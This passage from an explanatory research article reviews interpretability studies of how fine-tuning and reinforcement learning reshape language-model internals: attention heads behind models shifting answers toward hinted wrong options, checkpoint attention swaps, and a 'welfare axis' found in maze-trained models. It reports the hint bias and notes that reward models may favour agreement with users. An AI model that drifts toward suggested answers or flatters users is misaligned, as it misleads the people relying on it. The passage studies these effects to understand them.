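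The researchers first located the attention heads involved. In three instruction-tuned models, they took multiple-choice questions where a hint had changed the model's answer, then reset eight heads to the outputs they had produced without the hint. This restored 69% to 92% of the original answers across four kinds of hint. Resetting eight random heads restored at most 8%.

The researchers gave these heads in the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B the base model's weights for controlling which tokens they attend to and what they output. This should have reduced the bias if alignment had built it into the heads, but the model still chose the suggested answer about 80% of the time on the test questions. The result shows only that the change wasn't in the copied weights, because the heads still received inputs from the rest of the trained network.

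Base models also followed hints when the prompt was plain text. When Gupta and colleagues used chat format for both the base and aligned versions, alignment appeared to increase the bias toward hinted answers in four models. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format even without a hint, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change.

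A little training was enough to make the bias appear in chat format. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. The resulting model followed hints at least as often as the full SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads found in Meta's instruction-tuned model restored 54% to 73% of the answers that hints had changed. The fine-tuning seems to have made existing heads active in a new format.

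### What the last stage changed

Gupta and colleagues then compared DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 with the final models trained from them. In 12 of 13 tests, a hint raised the probability of the wrong answer more in the final model than in the DPO checkpoint, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. The increases were modest, about 5 percentage points for Tülu 3 8B on the standard hints.

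To find the cause, the researchers replaced one checkpoint's attention patterns in six middle layers with the other's. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, in both directions and in both model families. In Tülu 3, some random sets of layers moved the effect as far, but those sets included a layer with one of the important heads. New random sets without that layer moved the effect by less than 30%.

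The swap is strong evidence that the last stage changed how the model directs attention to information it already had. But that stage was RLVR, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training on preferences. The tests also used small sets of multiple-choice questions. When models answered freely, resetting the heads restored only 16% of changed answers in one model and 7% in another.

Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that DPO reduced toxic text by bypassing features the model had learned in pretraining, without removing them. Training can therefore change a model's behavior while leaving the old representation in place, and a different prompt or further training might activate it again.

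### Reward and punishment in a maze

A reward can also become linked to a representation with no obvious connection to the task. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models to move through mazes made of emoji chosen to have similar emotional associations. Reaching a ruler earned a positive reward, reaching a card index earned a negative one, and a receipt was neutral.

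After training, the researchers calculated a reward vector by comparing the activations for moves that led to the ruler with those for other moves. They calculated a punishment vector in the same way for moves that led to the card index, and tested both vectors on tasks unrelated to the maze. The punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it pointed in a similar direction to vectors for negative emotions. Adding it to a model's activations made the model describe itself more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more often and repeatedly revisit its reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

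The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, even when the researchers compared both outcomes only with neutral moves. They needed this comparison because the original calculation for each vector subtracted some of the activations used for the other, which could by itself have made the vectors point in opposite directions. Swapping which emoji earned the reward gave similar effects, so the emoji themselves can't explain the effects.

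The models already had this direction before maze training, and the training linked the maze's outcomes to it. When the researchers added vectors from a maze-trained model to one that had never seen the maze, the vectors had the same effects, even in a model that had only been pretrained. But vectors calculated from the maze activations of the model without maze training showed little of this structure.

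Han and colleagues call the direction a functional welfare axis, meaning that it reflects how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals. They do not claim that the models experience anything. In mathematics and general knowledge, the reward vector was also more active on correct answers than on incorrect ones, even among answers given with similar confidence. It may therefore be related to answer quality, although a broad distinction between success and failure could produce the same pattern.

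The effects largely remained when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. Learning which outcomes are good may therefore be enough for a model to start using the existing direction, even without a numerical reward.

### Adjustment or creation

The best evidence for adjustment comes from interventions on models at earlier stages of training. The maze vectors work before any maze training, and the heads behind the response to hints already affect the base models' answers. The OLMo-2 base models that Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied could also distinguish between instructions before SFT or DPO. These results are stronger evidence than a small average change in activations, which could hide an important new feature.

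There is also reason to expect reinforcement learning in particular to adjust existing representations. A policy learns from responses it already has some chance of writing, so strengthening an existing feature is an easy way to raise the reward.

Still, many small adjustments could add up to something new. Suppose a model already represents both an instruction not to add commentary and the end of a list, but never uses the two together. Training could teach it to stop when both are present. A probe for either one would find nothing new, although the model now performs a computation that it didn't before. The arithmetic features that Du and colleagues couldn't reproduce by steering may be an example.

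The tools are also biased toward finding that training adjusts existing representations. A shared dictionary can hold only a limited number of features, so it can miss those that only one checkpoint uses. Steering the base model can produce the trained behavior even if training produced it in a different way. On current evidence, short reinforcement-learning runs mostly change how the model uses existing representations. SFT on another model's text appears to create more new features, and the effect of long reinforcement-learning runs is much less certain.

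### From mathematics and mazes to preferences

None of these studies compares a policy's representations before and after reinforcement learning that uses a reward model trained on human preferences. Marks and colleagues' PPO experiments come close, but they used a simple sentiment reward and didn't probe the base models.

The argument from sampling should carry over best to preference training, because it depends on where the responses come from and not on how they are scored. It gives some reason to expect preference training to adjust existing representations too, at least early on.

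Preference training probably won't change the same features. The reward in Du and colleagues' experiment required a wrapper, so it's no surprise that training strengthened features for formatting. A reward model has no such rule, but it may give higher scores to long answers, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Features for these qualities could be the easiest to strengthen, and preference training might change them before it improves the content of answers. A reward model's score also depends on many more qualities than a check of one number does, so training might change a wider range of features.

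Results from DPO are a less reliable guide to this question because DPO, like SFT, often trains on text that other models wrote. Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that not sampling new responses during training affects the model's internals, but one DPO run isn't enough to establish how much.

To test this directly, researchers would train separate copies of one SFT checkpoint with PPO against a reward model, with DPO on the preferences used to train that reward model, and with more SFT on the preferred responses. They would save checkpoints throughout training and compare them on prompts like the fruit example, with many wordings of the instruction not to add commentary. They would also patch activations between the SFT and PPO checkpoints in both directions.

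If the SFT model stops adding remarks when researchers strengthen a direction it already has, PPO probably adjusted that direction. The case that PPO created a new representation would be stronger if a feature appeared only after PPO, removing it brought the remarks back, and a second training run produced it again.
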